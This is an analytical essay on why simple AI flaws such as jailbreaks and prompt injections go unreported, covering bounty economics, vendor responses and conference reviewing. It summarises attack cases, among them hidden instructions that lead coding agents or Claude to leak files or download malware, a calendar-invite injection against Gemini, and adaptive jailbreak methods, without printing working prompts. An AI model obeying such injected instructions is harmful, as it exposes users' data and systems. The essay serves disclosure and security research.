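People who run installed software are most at risk when a flaw has no CVE number. Many companies "pin" their tools, staying on one version so that an unexpected update doesn't break their work. They often rely on a scanner that checks those versions against published vulnerability records. If a flaw has no record, the scanner may report that the old version is safe.

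Google published an advisory for the Gemini CLI flaw on 24 April 2026 with a severity score of 10.0. VPN Central's *Google fixes critical Gemini CLI flaw that could execute commands* reports that the advisory listed no CVE number, and the CVE record did not follow until 24 June. A company that had pinned version 0.39.0 and scanned its computers every night using only CVE records would have missed the flaw for about 61 nights, while attackers could read the advisory. A scanner that also used vendors' advisories could have caught it sooner.

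As far as the published records show, neither the flaw's simplicity nor doubts about its severity caused Google's delay. But when a CVE number arrives two months late, a company with a pinned version stays exposed for those two months, whether the vendor was busy, disagreed with the finder or thought the attack too simple.

Finders also lose a chance at public credit. The OpsTree record, for example, credits the person who discovered the flaw, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a hosted assistant may have only a private email from the vendor. This affects both experts and beginners, but experts are more likely to have other published findings.

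## Whether simple AI flaws go unreported

A vendor that rejects a flaw report, underpays for it or doesn't assign it a CVE number can still have a record of the flaw, but there is no record if the finder never mentions it. An empty reporting queue may therefore mean that a product is secure, that people haven't looked for flaws, or that they haven't reported the ones they found.

HTTP request smuggling, an old attack on the way web servers separate one request from the next, shows that a flaw can exist without being reported. According to HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), the bounty platform had received no reports of it before 2017, but received 127 in 2018, 438 in 2019 and 848 in 2020. The researcher James Kettle published new work on the attack in 2019. Many of the servers had presumably been vulnerable all along.

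### Ways to estimate missing reports

The most direct method is to ask people who find flaws whether they have ever kept one to themselves. A survey can reveal non-reporting that no vendor could detect, but people forget, and the easiest people to survey are bug hunters who already report flaws.

A researcher can also collect public posts of working attacks and ask the vendor which ones it already knew about. If the vendor can match only 50 of 200 posts to earlier reports, the other 150 finders probably went public without telling the vendor. The method misses finders who told nobody, and it needs the vendor's private records. Published advisories are a poor substitute for those records because vendors sometimes pay for a report without publicising the flaw, as The Next Web reported of Comment and Control.

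Rediscovery gives another estimate. Suppose outsiders have reported 60 different flaws in a coding agent. The vendor hires a team that hasn't seen those reports, and the team finds 40 flaws, 24 of which are already in the queue. The queue therefore contains 60% of what the team found. If it contains the same share of all the flaws, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100$$

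where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two lists and $m$ is the overlap. About 40 flaws are missing from the queue, but the calculation can't separate flaws that somebody withheld from flaws that no outsider had found. It also tends to underestimate the total, because the easiest flaws are likely to appear on both lists. A vendor interested in simple flaws should do the calculation separately for easy and difficult ones.

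Different people have independently reported the same AI flaws. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger (2025) credits two other people with reporting a GitHub Copilot flaw that he also reported. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) mentions a flaw in an Anthropic file tool that Rehberger and Elad Beber found separately. These cases alone don't establish a rediscovery rate, which would also require the number of flaws that only one person reported.

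### The choice to report, post or stay silent

Once someone has found a flaw, the effort of finding it is already spent. A simple model of the next decision compares the value of a private report with the value of a public post:

$$V_{\text{report}} = (1-q)(1-d)\,b - t - \ell$$

$$V_{\text{post}} = a - t' - \ell'$$

Here $q$ is the chance of rejection, $d$ is the chance that an otherwise acceptable report is a duplicate, and $b$ is the bounty. A report takes time worth $t$ and has expected legal costs of $\ell$. A post takes time worth $t'$, has expected legal costs of $\ell'$, and brings attention worth $a$. A finder who stays silent has a payoff of zero.

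Suppose the bounty is $1,000, and a report has a 50% chance of rejection and an independent 40% chance of being a duplicate. The expected payout is $300. The report takes five hours, worth $200, and carries a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 legal bill, or $50 on average, so its net value is $50. A post takes an hour, worth $40, brings attention worth $150 and carries twice the legal risk, so its net value is $10.

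| Change to the example | Expected bounty | Value of reporting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $50 | Report |
| The flaw is easy to find, so the chance of a duplicate is 80% | $100 | −$150 | Post |
| The finder thinks the flaw looks trivial and expects an 80% chance of rejection | $120 | −$130 | Post |
| 80% chance of a duplicate, but the report takes half an hour | $100 | $30 | Report |
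| 80% chance of a duplicate, but reporting carries no legal risk | $100 | −$100 | Post |

People who find an easy flaw can be discouraged from reporting it because someone else may have reported it first, even if nobody looks down on easy flaws. A low opinion of such flaws can also discourage reports by making finders expect rejection. If a finder stays silent for this reason when the true chance of rejection is still 50%, the vendor loses a report that would have been worth sending.

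Whether someone posts a flaw also depends on their audience. An office worker with no followers might get only $20 worth of attention from a post, for a net loss of $120. If reporting the flaw isn't worthwhile either, that person stays silent, while a well-known researcher who found the same flaw would publish it. Public posts may therefore be a particularly poor guide to what beginners find.

The model leaves out a sense of duty, which will lead some people to report a flaw even when the model predicts they won't. In HackerOne's 2021 survey, 47% of hackers took part in disclosure programs that pay nothing, and about half of those did so out of a sense of responsibility.

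### Growth in AI reports

HackerOne (2025) said that valid AI reports on its platform rose by 210% in a year and that valid prompt injection reports rose by 540%. Prompt injection is the best-known attack that can be carried out in plain language, so the increase suggests that people are not generally reluctant to report easy AI flaws.

The number of programs involved grew even faster than AI reports as a whole. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, counts 1,121 programs that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report, up 270%. Valid AI reports per program therefore fell by about 16%:

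$$\frac{1 + 2.10}{1 + 2.70} \approx 0.84$$

Valid prompt injection reports per program rose by about 73%. This increase is not a very good measure of finders' willingness to report, since some programs had probably only just started accepting reports of AI flaws.

The share of surveyed researchers who worked on AI also rose, from 9% to 19%. HackerOne says that 82% were developing skills in prompt injection, but only 58% had trained in AI security, so the 82% is probably a share of that 58%. Either way, many bug hunters considered prompt injection worth learning. About 35% of the increase in valid AI reports concerned safety problems such as unethical use or unreliable output, so researchers do report these problems when a program accepts them.

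The number of reports can rise even as people report a smaller share of the flaws they find. If people found 200 flaws one year and reported 100, then found 1,000 the next year and reported 310, reports would have risen by 210% while the share reported fell from 50% to 31%. HackerOne can't measure this share because it can count only the flaws that people report.

Growth may have slowed since then. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) says that valid AI reports rose by 222% over two years. If HackerOne counted these reports the same way both times, they rose by only about 4% in the second year. Over the two years, valid reports of system prompt leakage rose by 557% and those of misinformation by 455%. Both flaws can take very little skill to find. HackerOne sells AI testing, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise such increases, but it also has records that outsiders can't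 see.

### Incidents that few vendors accept as reports

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public incidents. Content-safety problems made up 41% of the incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them.

The 41% is a share of incidents and the 5% is a share of companies, so the gap between them is not an estimate of underreporting. Five percent of the sample is about 13 companies, which could account for a large or small share of the incidents depending on how many people use their products. OpenAI, which accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions, excluded these problems from its bounty at the time.

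The incidents came from a public database that relies on press coverage and submissions. Piao and colleagues warn that it favours newsworthy events, such as political misinformation, and may miss technical flaws that vendors fix quietly. Many of the incidents were also not kept secret. Someone who gives a newspaper a screenshot of a chatbot's racist answer reaches far more people than they would through a bounty report. The comparison is better evidence that people who find harmful content have few formal places to report it than that they keep it to themselves.

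### Reasons finders give for staying silent

Many people who look for conventional flaws have left some unreported. According to HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018), nearly one hacker in four had withheld a flaw because the company had no channel for reporting it. In *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), nearly two-thirds said they had chosen not to report a bug. Their reasons included threatening legal language on the company's website (38%) and the lack of an obvious channel for reporting (21%).

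A year later, half of the hackers surveyed said they had withheld a bug. Of those, 27% had no channel for reporting it, another 27% had previously found the company unresponsive or difficult, and 19% were not offered a bounty. HackerOne's *Half of Security Professionals Choose Cybersecurity Risk Over Working with Ethical Hackers* (2023) reports that the lack of a clear channel was again the most common reason in 2023.

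Simplicity doesn't appear as a reason in any of these published results, or in any known survey or interview study of people who find AI flaws. This is weak evidence against the idea that people withhold flaws because they seem too simple, since the surveys may never have offered that answer. The three reasons published in 2021 add up to 73%, so at least 27% of the hackers who had withheld a bug must have had some other reason. The HackerOne report's summary attributes every case to unclear processes and bad experiences, but the detailed figures don't support that.

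HackerOne's surveys also miss most of the people who experiment with chatbots. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 13.7% of participants said they had once tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and 14.0% had tried several times. They did it for entertainment, to explore the chatbot's limits or to get specific information, in roughly equal numbers. Not all of them will have succeeded, and some who did may have reported nothing because they never thought of it as a security flaw, rather than because it seemed too simple.

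*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) interviewed more committed jailbreakers, who often described curiosity or play as a major motivation. But it covered only people who share their methods openly, so it excluded anyone who kept quiet.

A better survey would ask people about the last AI flaw they found and did not report. It would offer "I thought it was too simple", "I thought the vendor already knew" and "I expected a rejection" as separate answers, and let people choose more than one. It would also need to include ordinary users, the group least likely to have a HackerOne account, because they are the most likely to find simple flaws.

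### Missing channels and unanswered reports

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that outsiders had too little incentive to report bias and safety problems in AI, and no formal process for doing so. Some companies have since created one, but it is still patchy for jailbreaks. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, surveyed the reporting options in an AI Frontiers article.

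| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, with a confidentiality agreement; open, unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons inside its products |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A safety email address |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure program |

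Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, which let them flag a particular answer but not explain the method behind it. Google didn't acknowledge the feedback or promise to act on it. This process might be enough for reporting a single rude reply, but it is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave, who has contacts at many of the companies, has had more success getting their attention, but he says they dispute how serious his findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

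The two have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email, so they go too far in writing that there is no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak outside a bounty program. Their stronger complaint is that someone who emails a report has no assurance that anyone will read it.

AI Frontiers suggests that vendors may prefer not to answer because a record of known risks could help someone sue them. It cites OpenAI's testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm as evidence that AI companies worry about liability, although OpenAI later withdrew its support. This evidence doesn't show why xAI ignored an email, and an understaffed safety team would explain the silence equally well.

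Johann Rehberger's work in 2025 covered more vendors. That August he published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace the Red, mostly about prompt injection in AI coding tools. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists them all. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on the project, counts more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. Rehberger clearly didn't consider such attacks too simple to report, and he spent $500 of his own money on access to one of the tools.

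| Product | Date reported in 2025 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 6 April | Acknowledged within days, then no answer to follow-up questions for over 120 days |
| Claude Code | 26 May | Rated high severity and fixed in 11 days |
| Cline | 29 May | No fix or discussion of one after more than 90 days |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July | Fixed in 12 days |

The dates for Claude Code and Amazon Q come from Rehberger's conference slides, and the history for Devin comes from Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. Devin's maker, Cognition, already had a public address for security reports, according to its *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), so having a reporting channel was not enough.

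Cline also had a channel for security reports, but nobody seemed to be reading it. Embrace the Red's *Cline* describes how Rehberger waited 35 days, then opened a public issue saying that nobody was looking at security reports. The project closed the issue the same day without discussing a fix. It has since published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

All four products were vulnerable to prompt injection, but two vendors fixed the problem in under two weeks and the other two didn't fix it for months. A shared contempt for simple attacks can't explain this difference. Willison thought that, for most of the unfixed flaws, a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

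Anthropic's response to one of Rehberger's reports does fit the idea that vendors discount simple attacks. Anthropic closed the report, which described the web page that used one plain request to make Claude download malware, saying that a disclaimer already warned users of the risk. It did fix the Claude Code flaw, which let certain commands run without approval, including some that could leak data. That flaw took more investigation to find, but it also had an obvious repair.

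HiddenLayer had similar trouble reporting a flaw in Windsurf that let an attacker use hidden instructions to steal a secret from a developer's files (*SAI Security Advisory*, 2025). HiddenLayer emailed the company on 1 August, followed up two weeks later, and had received no reply when it published the flaw on 17 October.

Rehberger and HiddenLayer reported all of these flaws, but an amateur who gets no answer may not report the next one. A professional has more reason to keep reporting, because publishing an ignored finding can bring some attention. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) gives pressure on unresponsive vendors as one of the project's aims.

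### Legal threats and confidentiality agreements

Some people who find flaws have good reason to fear legal trouble. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists, half of whom had received at least one legal threat over their work. It was a pilot survey, and people who have been threatened may be more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

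Trying to make an AI tool produce harmful output usually breaks the vendor's terms of use, which adds a problem specific to AI. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) says that the terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact findings.

A safe-harbour clause is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of a disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others, which means roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offer one. The policies that mention AI also tend to be more complete in other ways, with 65% promising a response time compared with 31% of the others. The difference in safe-harbour clauses may therefore reflect more experienced security teams rather than a special concern for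 AI researchers. A clause may not protect a jailbreaker if the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

Legal risk should discourage people from reporting difficult flaws as well as easy ones. It could still deter reports of easy flaws more, since an expected legal cost of $50 matters more to someone hoping for a $100 reward than to someone hoping for $10,000. But many people post jailbreaks on social media under their own accounts or pseudonyms, so fear of the vendor's lawyers evidently doesn't stop everyone from disclosing flaws.

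Confidentiality agreements also affect the choice, because finders who sign them give up the attention they could get from publishing. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's has similar terms. AI Frontiers quotes a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask".

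Bug hunters in general seem less bothered by confidentiality agreements. HackerOne (2023) found that only 9% avoided a target because of one and 14% because they couldn't publish, both down from 2022. But people who refuse such agreements may not be on HackerOne, and researchers whose careers depend on publishing have more to lose than hunters who live on bounties. For an amateur with a one-sentence jailbreak and no plans to publish, the agreement probably matters less than the accompanying application process.

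### Flaws that everyone already knows about

The closest documented case of a simple flaw going unreported is in *ADVERSA* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks. The researcher got past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with familiar tactics, such as presenting a request as academic work or a simulation. The researcher did not notify any of the vendors before publication, because the tactics were widely known and the work had found "no novel technical vulnerability".

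Saying that the flaw was already known is close to saying that it was too simple, but whether an attack is new depends on whether anyone has tried or published it before, not on how difficult it is. The researcher also published the results, so the vendors could read about the problem, but left out the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of the test objectives.

Finders can be right that a vendor already knows a general tactic can work, but the vendor may not know that a particular version still works on its current model. AI Frontiers argues that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, the exact prompts behind *ADVERSA* could have been useful to the three vendors even though the tactics were old.

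A vendor's response can also persuade people that a type of flaw isn't worth reporting. Rehberger later found that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic first called this a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, and then accepted that such flaws were in scope. Someone who heard only the first answer might reasonably have decided not to report a similar flaw.

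### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to make four changes soon. Confidentiality agreements should let researchers inform governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Companies should also publish the criteria they use to judge severity, accept reports about many kinds of harm all year, and share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

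One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse. A finder would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected company and the relevant governments, and give them a limited time to respond before the finder could publish. Participating companies would fund the bounties. CERT/CC has done similar work for conventional software since 1988 and can already receive AI reports through FLARE-AI, a reporting form by Longpre and colleagues.

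A clearinghouse would make reporting faster and let the finder receive both a bounty and public credit. It would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But AI Frontiers also calls for it to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. That makes sense for weapons-related jailbreaks, but it would put off a casual user who found a flaw in five minutes and doesn't want to submit identification.

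A clearinghouse that made reporting very easy would receive too many reports. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 14% of them have tried several times to get around its refusals, and 1% of that group send a report. The clearinghouse would receive 1,400 reports, and checking them at half an hour each would take 700 hours. Most would probably describe tricks the vendor already knew about. A short form, with similar reports grouped automatically, would let casual users contribute without someone having to read every report in full.

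## How conferences and reviewers treat simple attacks

Someone who finds a simple attack may want academic credit as well as a fix. In computer science, that credit usually comes from a conference paper, which a few reviewers read before the conference accepts or rejects it. The bluntest criticism of jailbreak papers comes from a researcher who studies attacks on AI. Readers can easily mistake it for a complaint that jailbreaks are too simple.

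### Rando's objection to jailbreak papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepts blog posts as well as papers. In 2025 it accepted Javier Rando's post *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, which advises researchers not to work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

Rando argues that jailbreak researchers now compete over success rates the way research teams competed over accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. In a typical paper, they take a model they know one method can break and show that a variant of that method works 5% more often. Rando wants authors to ask whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one, which he considers "not very interesting academically". As evidence, he points out that people who test defences still use the original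 GCG attack instead of its slightly better successors.

He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* says that after a famous article explained how to exploit them, academics looked for fundamentally new ways to exploit overflows, or for defences, instead of writing hundreds of papers about further examples. The comparison leaves out that people who found individual overflows could record them in the CVE catalogue. A jailbreak usually can't get a CVE number, so its finder has more reason to write a paper.

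Rando would still welcome a paper that breaks a defence whose makers claim it is robust, reveals an unknown weakness, or examines a new type of system, such as agents. He advises against inventing another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, because researchers already know both can work. He also sees little value in showing that a small change gets an attack past a patch, since patches rarely fix the underlying weakness.

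Rando's test does not depend on how difficult an attack is. He credits the first jailbreaks with exposing a real vulnerability, although some were just a single instruction. A mathematically elaborate improvement to GCG would fail the test if it exploited the same weakness as the original. In practice, though, his advice rules out simple attacks more often than difficult ones. His most common example of repetition is role-play, and almost anyone can write a new scenario.

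The version on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies from colleagues. One argues that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees that judging one's own work is hard but thinks such advice still encourages people to reflect. Another argues that even incremental papers train people who may later make a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would prefer them to learn on more promising problems.

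The last reply is that models are becoming harder to break. Rando attributes most of that progress to the layers of protection around closed commercial systems, and wrote in 2025 that people had broken every system in some way. FAR.AI has since failed to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models, though with a limited budget.

Some evidence supports Rando's claim that jailbreak papers repeat one another. Paper Notes' *LLM Safety* summarises a study that extracted about 17,000 attack "skills" from 32 papers and compressed them into roughly 400 basic ones. The researchers could use a small number of these to reconstruct attacks they had left out. But they also trained models on combinations of the skills, which made the models more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks. The repetitive papers therefore provided useful training material, which supports the colleagues who defended incremental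 work.

### Why small improvements are hard to judge

Reviewers often can't tell how much better a new attack is than earlier ones, which makes it harder to filter out repetitive papers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

Earlier research on fooling image classifiers had clear rules. An attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, often 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Jailbreak researchers have no such limit on what an attacker may type and no formal definition of a harmful answer. If someone asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the attack has technically worked, but nobody has learned anything from it. Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers have no clear standard for which prompts count as valid or novel attacks.

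Researchers often use another language model to grade the answers, which causes further problems. Some graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. An attack may also confuse the grader as well as the target. A defence with a filter that resembles the grader can get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a reviewer who tries to repeat an experiment may be testing a different system.

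Even with a perfect grader, chance could explain a 5-point improvement. Suppose an old attack succeeds on 70 of 100 harmful requests and a new one on 75 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

The 95% range for the true difference therefore runs from about 7 points worse to 17 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point improvement, the researchers would need about 1,280 requests per attack, or fewer if they tested both attacks on the same requests. A reviewer may reject such a paper because they doubt that the improvement exists.

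Rando and colleagues see at least two good reasons to write a paper about an attack: to expose a real-world security problem, or to advance scientific understanding. They want authors to say which reason applies and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly. A simple attack can count as a real security problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure it precisely. When the goal is scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, well-defined problems that researchers can study rigorously.

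They also record the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from toy examples to real security. A reviewer who demanded precise measurement from every paper could therefore reject many plain-language attacks on real products, even with no objection to easy attacks.

### Simple attacks that ICLR accepted

ICLR has accepted at least two prominent papers that emphasised how simple their attacks were. Both papers added a good deal to the basic trick.

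In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined a handwritten template with random search. The search made random changes to the end of a prompt and kept those that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They reported a 100% success rate on 12 models, including GPT-4o and a model trained specifically to resist GCG.

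The basic method is to write a persuasive template and then guess. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that it applies broadly by testing it on models from many developers. They also showed the importance of adapting attacks to their targets, which *The Attacker Moves Second* later confirmed for published defences. In March 2026, Paper Digest ranked the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues tenth among the most influential from ICLR 2025.

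The paper's method is simple only in comparison with GCG, which uses calculus to choose its changes. An attacker still has to write a program and read the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which most people couldn't do without training. The paper therefore shows that ICLR's reviewers will accept a method without much mathematics, but not that they welcome attacks anyone could carry out.

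The other example is much closer to a low-skill exploit. In November 2023, researchers announced that a single odd instruction could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training text, including a real person's email address and phone number. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they call the attack "kind of silly". The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted that description in *Extracting GPT's Training Data* (Schneier on Security, 2023) and called the work clever.

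Anyone could have typed the instruction, but it was harder to prove that the output was real training data, because a chatbot can invent a convincing email address. The researchers downloaded about 10 terabytes of web pages, indexed them for fast searching, and looked for long passages that matched ChatGPT's output word for word. They recovered several megabytes of training data for about $200. In their strongest test, over 5% of the output consisted of exact copies at least 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

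Expertise also helped the researchers recognise the problem. Milad Nasr, one of the researchers, noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team didn't understand it until 31 July, when it found the same passages in a public collection of training text. ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users at the time, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody else had noticed the problem. Some users may have seen strange output without being able to tell what it was.

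The researchers also argued that ChatGPT had seemed to memorise almost nothing because its later training hid the memorised text. Their instruction made it emit such text about 150 times as often. They said OpenAI could easily block the instruction, but the model would still contain the text, so other attacks might get it out.

ICLR accepted a version of this work as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025). Javier Rando, the second author, also told people not to write jailbreak papers, in a piece that ICLR accepted the same year. This is good evidence that he doesn't object to silly-looking attacks when the authors learn something new from them.

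Rando's criteria are harder to apply to the work of Galisai and colleagues, who automatically reworded harmful requests in five literary styles, including one that imitates theological debate. Success rates ranged from 37% to 65% across the styles. Another literary disguise sounds like the repetition Rando complains about, but Galisai and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say they contribute evidence of a broader failure, in which models recognise the familiar wording of a harmful request and miss its purpose. A reviewer could reasonably accept or reject that argument, and their paper is a preprint, so it doesn't show what a conference would decide.

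*Speak Easy*, by Chan, Ri and colleagues, says that existing studies concentrate on jailbreaks that take technical expertise. It instead examines simple, everyday conversations and asks whether the answers would help an average person do harm. If the paper is right about existing studies, reviewers may have rejected simpler work, or researchers may have preferred technical work.

### Academic attacks and real attackers

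The complaint that academics prefer sophisticated attacks is older than ChatGPT. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined why companies paid so little attention to research on fooling machine-learning systems. Many academic attacks depend on calculating a gradient, which measures how a small change to an input would affect the model's answer.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. They then got data from a security company whose system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that people had known for decades.

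They also reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers measured the resources an attack needs by the number of queries the attacker sends to the target.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-place method. The main advantage of a simple attack is that it takes little time and labour, so researchers who count only queries may overlook its value, whatever they think of simplicity.

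The review covers only accepted papers, so it can't show that the conferences rejected papers on simple attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the findings of all the papers they reviewed are still significant.

Researchers still disagree about this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network break-ins, repeats, without a new search, the earlier finding that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. These claims support the paper's own proposal to avoid resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks.

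*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but assumes that they could follow much the same procedure with random guesses. On that view, a gradient attack lets researchers quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

Researchers and criminals now use some of the same attacks against language models. The criminals who attacked Cline used a plain-language prompt injection, a type of attack that academics also study. Rando and colleagues note that most prompt injections in research rely on handwritten instructions, which often work.

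### How security reviewers judge novelty

Interviews with reviewers give more direct evidence of what they value. In *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 reviewers from the leading security conferences about what they look for in a paper.

| Criterion | Reviewers who mentioned it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 |
| Correctness | 9 |
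| A complete evaluation | 7 |
| Good writing | 6 |
| Relevance to the conference | 4 |
| Practicality | 3 |
| Impact | 3 |

Novelty was by far the most common criterion, but reviewers defined it differently. Some wanted a new problem, others a new solution or insight, and one looked for a new method, a new attack or anything previously unknown. A simple attack could meet several of these definitions. Three reviewers mentioned technical soundness, correctness or depth, the listed criteria closest to a preference for difficult work.

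Soneji and colleagues also collected 52 reasons for rejecting a paper. Some, such as "trivial advancement" and "incremental papers", concern how much a paper adds to earlier work. None of the 52 is that the method is too simple. One is unnecessary obfuscation, so at least one reviewer would penalise authors for making a simple idea look complicated.

The interviews by Soneji and colleagues are fairly good evidence that security reviewers don't openly treat simplicity as a fault. But reviewers may not recognise the bias in themselves, or may not want to admit it. The interviews also ended in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so nobody was discussing plain-language attacks on chatbots. A reviewer today might sincerely call a jailbreak a "trivial advancement" because it is only one sentence long.

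The interviews also describe how much depends on luck. Reviewers tend to agree about very good and very bad papers but reach seemingly random decisions about the rest, and authors can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere until it gets in. If a borderline paper has a 25% chance each time, its chance of acceptance within three attempts is

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$$

A doctoral student who needs publications will probably keep resubmitting a rejected paper, while a bug hunter with a one-sentence attack may give up after the first rejection or just post the attack online. Conferences could therefore publish fewer simple attacks from practitioners even if every reviewer were fair.

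ICLR is a good place to look for bias against simple attacks because it publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) analyses how ICLR's 2025 reviewers discussed novelty. The reviewers checked authors' claims against earlier work and distinguished better implementations from new concepts. Some focused on the method, while others judged the system as a whole. The study selected papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, and it doesn't separate out attack papers.

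No known study counts how often reviewers call an attack "too simple" or say it has "limited novelty". Such a study should also check whether the reviewer names an earlier paper with the same attack, because a reviewer who names one is objecting to repetition, as Rando does, rather than to simplicity.

### Conference rules in 2026

The 2026 conference rules most likely to affect jailbreak papers are general ones. USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to the security or privacy of computer systems, according to Cipher's *Upcoming Conferences*. A paper about an email assistant that leaks private messages plainly meets this requirement, but one about making a chatbot tell offensive jokes might not, even if the jailbreak took months to develop.

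USENIX also requires authors to share their research materials or explain why they can't. For a jailbreak paper, those materials may include prompts that still work. Authors can withhold the prompts and give a reason, but this makes the results harder for other researchers to check. If authors do share the prompts, the vendor may have blocked those prompts in the meantime.

USENIX Security and ACM CCS both limit each author to seven submissions per cycle. Such a high limit will hardly discourage anyone from submitting one small variation on an old jailbreak.

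The organisers of ACM CCS evidently take at least one simple attack seriously. Their *Call for Papers* says they may reject any submission that tries to disrupt reviewing, and gives prompt injection as an example. An author can carry out that attack by adding a sentence of hidden text to a paper.

### Talks, awards and jobs

Security researchers can also earn a reputation at industry conferences, where simple attacks on AI have had some success. The best-known prizes are the Pwnie Awards, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON. Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) lists Zenity Labs as the winner in the category for best AI security research, for a new class of attack that takes over AI-powered browsers without the user doing anything.

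A prompt injection that let attackers take over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI won another award that year, for "Most Epic Fail". An award for the worst failure mocks the company more than it honours the finder, so a very easy and harmful attack may embarrass the vendor without earning the finder much admiration.

The Pwnie Awards gave finders more credit in an earlier list of nominees, apparently from 2025. In the "Most Innovative" category, they nominated Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, who had shown that an attacker could hijack Google's Gemini assistant by putting instructions in the subject of a calendar invitation. The attack takes little skill to repeat, but the researchers had found a new way to get instructions to the assistant and demonstrated that it would misuse its permissions.

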